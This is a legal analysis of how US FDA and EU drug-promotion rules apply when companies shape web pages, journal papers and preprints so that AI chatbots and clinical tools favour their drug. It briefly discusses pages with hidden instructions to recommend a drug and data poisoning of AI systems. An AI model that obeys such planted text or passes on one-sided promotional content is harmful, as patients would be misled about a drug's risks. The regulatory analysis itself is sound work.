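Under US law, a prescription drug is misbranded, and so illegal to sell, if its maker's advertisements lack a true statement of its effectiveness, its side effects and the conditions in which patients should not take it. FDA regulations also require fair balance, which means an advertisement can't describe the benefits at length without a balancing account of the risks. It must also include the facts that matter to its claims. The advocacy group Public Citizen quotes these rules in a 2026 petition to ban prescription drug advertising to the public.

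Fair balance requires a company promoting drug A to present the drug's risks along with its benefits. It doesn't require the company to mention that drugs B, C and D work just as well. A separate rule bars unsupported claims that one drug is better than another, but a page can promote drug A without making such a claim.

Companies usually send advertisements to the FDA when they first publish them, so a misleading one can run for months before anyone objects. The FDA can then ask the company to stop, require a corrective advertisement, or go to court.

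A web page that describes drug A's benefits at the top and its risks further down might meet all these rules. But if an AI system retrieves only the top of the page, the patient reads about the benefits and not the risks, a description the company could not lawfully have published on its own.

### Is a company responsible for a chatbot's version?

The FDA does not seem to have addressed this question directly. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Jason Cober, who worked at the agency for 17 years, told a conference that no FDA guideline explains how companies may use AI in promotion, so they have to infer the agency's view.

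The closest guidance is about blogs and social media, the FDA's *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media* (2014). According to the FDA's website, it was still a draft in April 2026. It explains which online promotion a company must submit to the agency, and in doing so sets out when a company is responsible:

- It is responsible for promotion on any site that it owns, controls or influences, even if its influence is small.
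- It is responsible for what its employees, paid bloggers and other agents write about the drug.
- If it only supplies text to an independent site, it is responsible for that text but not for the rest of the site.
- If it only gives money and has no say over the content, it is not responsible for the site.

By this test, drug A's maker would be responsible for a chatbot's answers if the company runs the chatbot or reviews its answers before patients see them. If an independent chatbot paraphrases an ordinary product page and leaves out the risks, the company is probably responsible only for the page.

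Generative engine optimisation is harder to classify. The company has no agreement with the chatbot's developer, but it wrote the page so that the chatbot would repeat it. The FDA could count this as influence, even if limited. The company could reply that the draft's examples involve editing, reviewing or placing content on someone else's site, and that it did none of these. The company's reading seems closer to the draft, at least if the page is accurate. A page with hidden instructions to recommend drug A would be much harder to defend. No court or FDA decision appears to have settled the question.

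The company may not have to correct the chatbot either. The FDA's *Addressing Misinformation About Medical Devices and Prescription Drugs* (2024), also a draft, covers false or misleading statements by third parties not acting for the company, including statements that omit important facts. Correcting them is voluntary. To encourage corrections, the FDA would not enforce its usual advertising requirements against them, so a correction could mention only the risks relevant to the point being corrected. The maker of drug A would have a commercial reason to correct a chatbot that exaggerates the drug's side effects, but little reason to correct one that omits them. Its corrections would also add web pages about drug A that AI systems could retrieve.

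### Papers about unapproved uses

Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved, but a company can break the law by promoting those uses. Suppose the FDA has approved drug A only for high blood pressure, and a journal article suggests that it also protects the kidneys. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) describes how the company can share that article with doctors without the FDA treating the sharing, on its own, as evidence of promotion.

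When a company shares a journal article about a use the FDA has not approved, the study should be sound and the journal should be independent and peer-reviewed. The company should state that the use is unapproved and keep the article on a different web page from its advertising. If the journal retracts the article, the company should stop sharing it and take it down where it can. The FDA warns that sharing papers with distorted results or fraudulent data may break the law on false labelling.

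The company should also name any author, editor or other contributor it was paying at the time. The FDA supports this recommendation with the Cochrane comparison by Lundh's team. A ghostwriting firm such as DesignWrite would presumably count as a contributor.

However, these statements accompany only the copy that the company shares, so a crawler that collects the article from the journal's website will not collect them. An AI system can also retrieve the article and the company's advertising for the same question and combine them in one answer, which undoes the separation that the FDA wants.

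The guidance is a set of recommendations. In March 2026 the FDA's website still described it as "not for current implementation" because the White House budget office had not yet approved the guidance's request for information from companies.

### When a clinical AI system counts as a device

The FDA regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device unless it meets four conditions, which Congress added to the law in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains them. It is dated 29 January 2026, and the FDA lists it as final. To fall outside device regulation, the software must:

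- not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
- work from medical information, such as patient records, published studies and guidelines
- support health professionals, not patients
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software

A tool that gives doctors a ranked list of blood-pressure drugs could meet all four conditions, since the FDA accepts a "prioritized list" of treatment options. If a company's campaign moves drug A from third place to first, the tool's legal status does not change. A tool that names only drug A is less likely to qualify, because the FDA tolerates single recommendations only where one option is clinically appropriate, and in this example four are.

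The conditions also do little to keep out literature shaped by commercial interests. The FDA's examples of "well-understood and accepted sources" include peer-reviewed papers, so a ghostwritten review would appear to qualify. The guidance describes acceptable medical information as independently verified and "not omitting material information". The published antidepressant trials would have failed that standard, but it is unclear whether the FDA expects developers to look for missing trials.

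Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients counts as a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some lower-risk products. General chatbots may not count as devices. The law firm Mintz (2023) argued that a chatbot has no medical purpose in the legal sense unless a company promotes it as a source of medical advice. That argument is weaker now that some chatbots have special health functions. Still, according to Akin Gump's *States Confront Oversight of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* (2026), the FDA appears to be leaving enforcement to the states.

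*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft the FDA issued in January 2025 for software that counts as a device, lists data poisoning among the security threats that AI can bring and describes attackers who insert false or altered data. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected devices have also had to submit a plan for handling security flaws and a list of software components, which need not include the articles a model was trained on. A ranked-list tool that meets the four conditions is not a device, so these requirements do not apply to it.

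### European rules

A 2001 directive requires EU countries to ban the advertising of prescription medicines to the public, although companies may advertise them to doctors. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice are relevant to AI answers. In *Damgaard* (2009), the court held that information from a third party can count as advertising even if the third party acts independently of the manufacturer. In *MSD Sharp & Dohme* (2011), it allowed a manufacturer to put a medicine's complete, unaltered leaflet online for people who look for it, but not to select or rewrite the information for promotional reasons.

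An optimised page that presents drug A to European patients would probably be illegal even if every sentence were true. In theory, a developer whose chatbot repeats the page's claims could be advertising too, but a court would have to find that the developer meant to promote the drug, which seems unlikely if nobody had paid it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk AI systems resistant to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "data poisoning", the article's term for attacks that manipulate the training data. False text in a search index is not training data, so it would have to come under the article's more general wording. The word "unauthorised" also describes an intruder better than a company that publishes a lawful article on its own website.

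Article 10 is better suited to ordinary bias in the literature. It requires developers of high-risk systems to consider where their training data came from and to examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health or safety.

Neither article applies to clinical AI systems yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage. It delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

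### Four ways to promote drug A

Suppose the maker of drug A, which is approved for high blood pressure, tries four ways of getting AI systems to name the drug first. The table shows how the rules most likely apply to each, though no court has tested them on AI answers.

| Text | Who would be liable in the US | Who would be liable in the EU | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| False preprint about an invented trial | The company, if it was behind the preprint or used it in promotion | The company, on the same condition | Proving who was behind it |
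| Ghostwritten review in a journal | The company, if it uses the review in misleading promotion | The company, on the same condition | Discovering who wrote it |
| Optimised web page, all claims true | Nobody, if the page includes the risks; otherwise the company | The company, if the page promotes the drug to the public | The chatbot, not the company, writes the answer |
| Labelled advertisement inside a tool for doctors | Nobody, if the advertisement is accurate and balanced | Nobody, if it also meets national rules and only professionals see it | Showing that the advertisement changed the answers |

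Promotion rules apply to drug companies and those acting for them. They would not cover a stranger who posted a false preprint for fun, though fraud law might apply to someone who did it for money. A patient who received drug A because of the preprint would have trouble suing the company or the AI developer, since drug A is a suitable treatment and the patient may not have been harmed.

A ghostwritten review's named authors and ghostwriters mostly answer to journals and universities. Drug law applies more clearly to what the company does with the review, such as giving copies to doctors. Even the lawsuits against Wyeth were about breast cancer rather than ghostwriting.

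The company remains responsible for the optimised page even if it hires an agency to write the text. It is also responsible for comparison sites and comments that the agency produces on its behalf.

Under the FDA's 2014 draft, a company that suggests where its message should appear on an independent site must also submit the surrounding pages, but a tool that writes a new answer to every question has no fixed page to submit. Labelling the advertisement may satisfy the law without protecting the answer, as the experiments by Omar's team showed. If the tool's operator promises, as OpenEvidence does, that advertising cannot affect the answers, and the promise proves false, US law against deceptive business claims could apply to the operator.

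### Enforcement so far

The FDA has recently become more active against misleading promotion. National Law Review's *FDA's Focus Returns to Compounding and Telehealth* (2026) counts about 80 warning letters and 40 milder "untitled" letters in September 2025, 30 warning letters in March 2026 and 25 in June. Most of these letters concerned online sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs, which pharmacies mix and the FDA has not approved. Public Citizen counts only 40 letters from the FDA's drug promotion office between 2017 and 2023, seven of them about sponsored social media posts.

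Later in 2026 the FDA objected to claims about an experimental ketamine drug for depression, according to RAPS's *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug*. The agency has also asked Congress for more power over misleading advertisements that lack fair balance.

No regulator in the United States or the EU appears to have acted against a company for placing text to change an AI system's answers. Two recent cases involved AI in other ways. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) discusses a company that relied too heavily on AI output, apparently in its manufacturing records. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over chatbot characters that allegedly claimed to be health professionals.

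As Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* describes, the FDA's 2026 letters are based on the overall impression an advertisement gives consumers, so an advertisement can break the law even if every statement in it is true. This approach could catch a page that lists only a drug's advantages, but the FDA would be judging the company's page, not the chatbot's answer.
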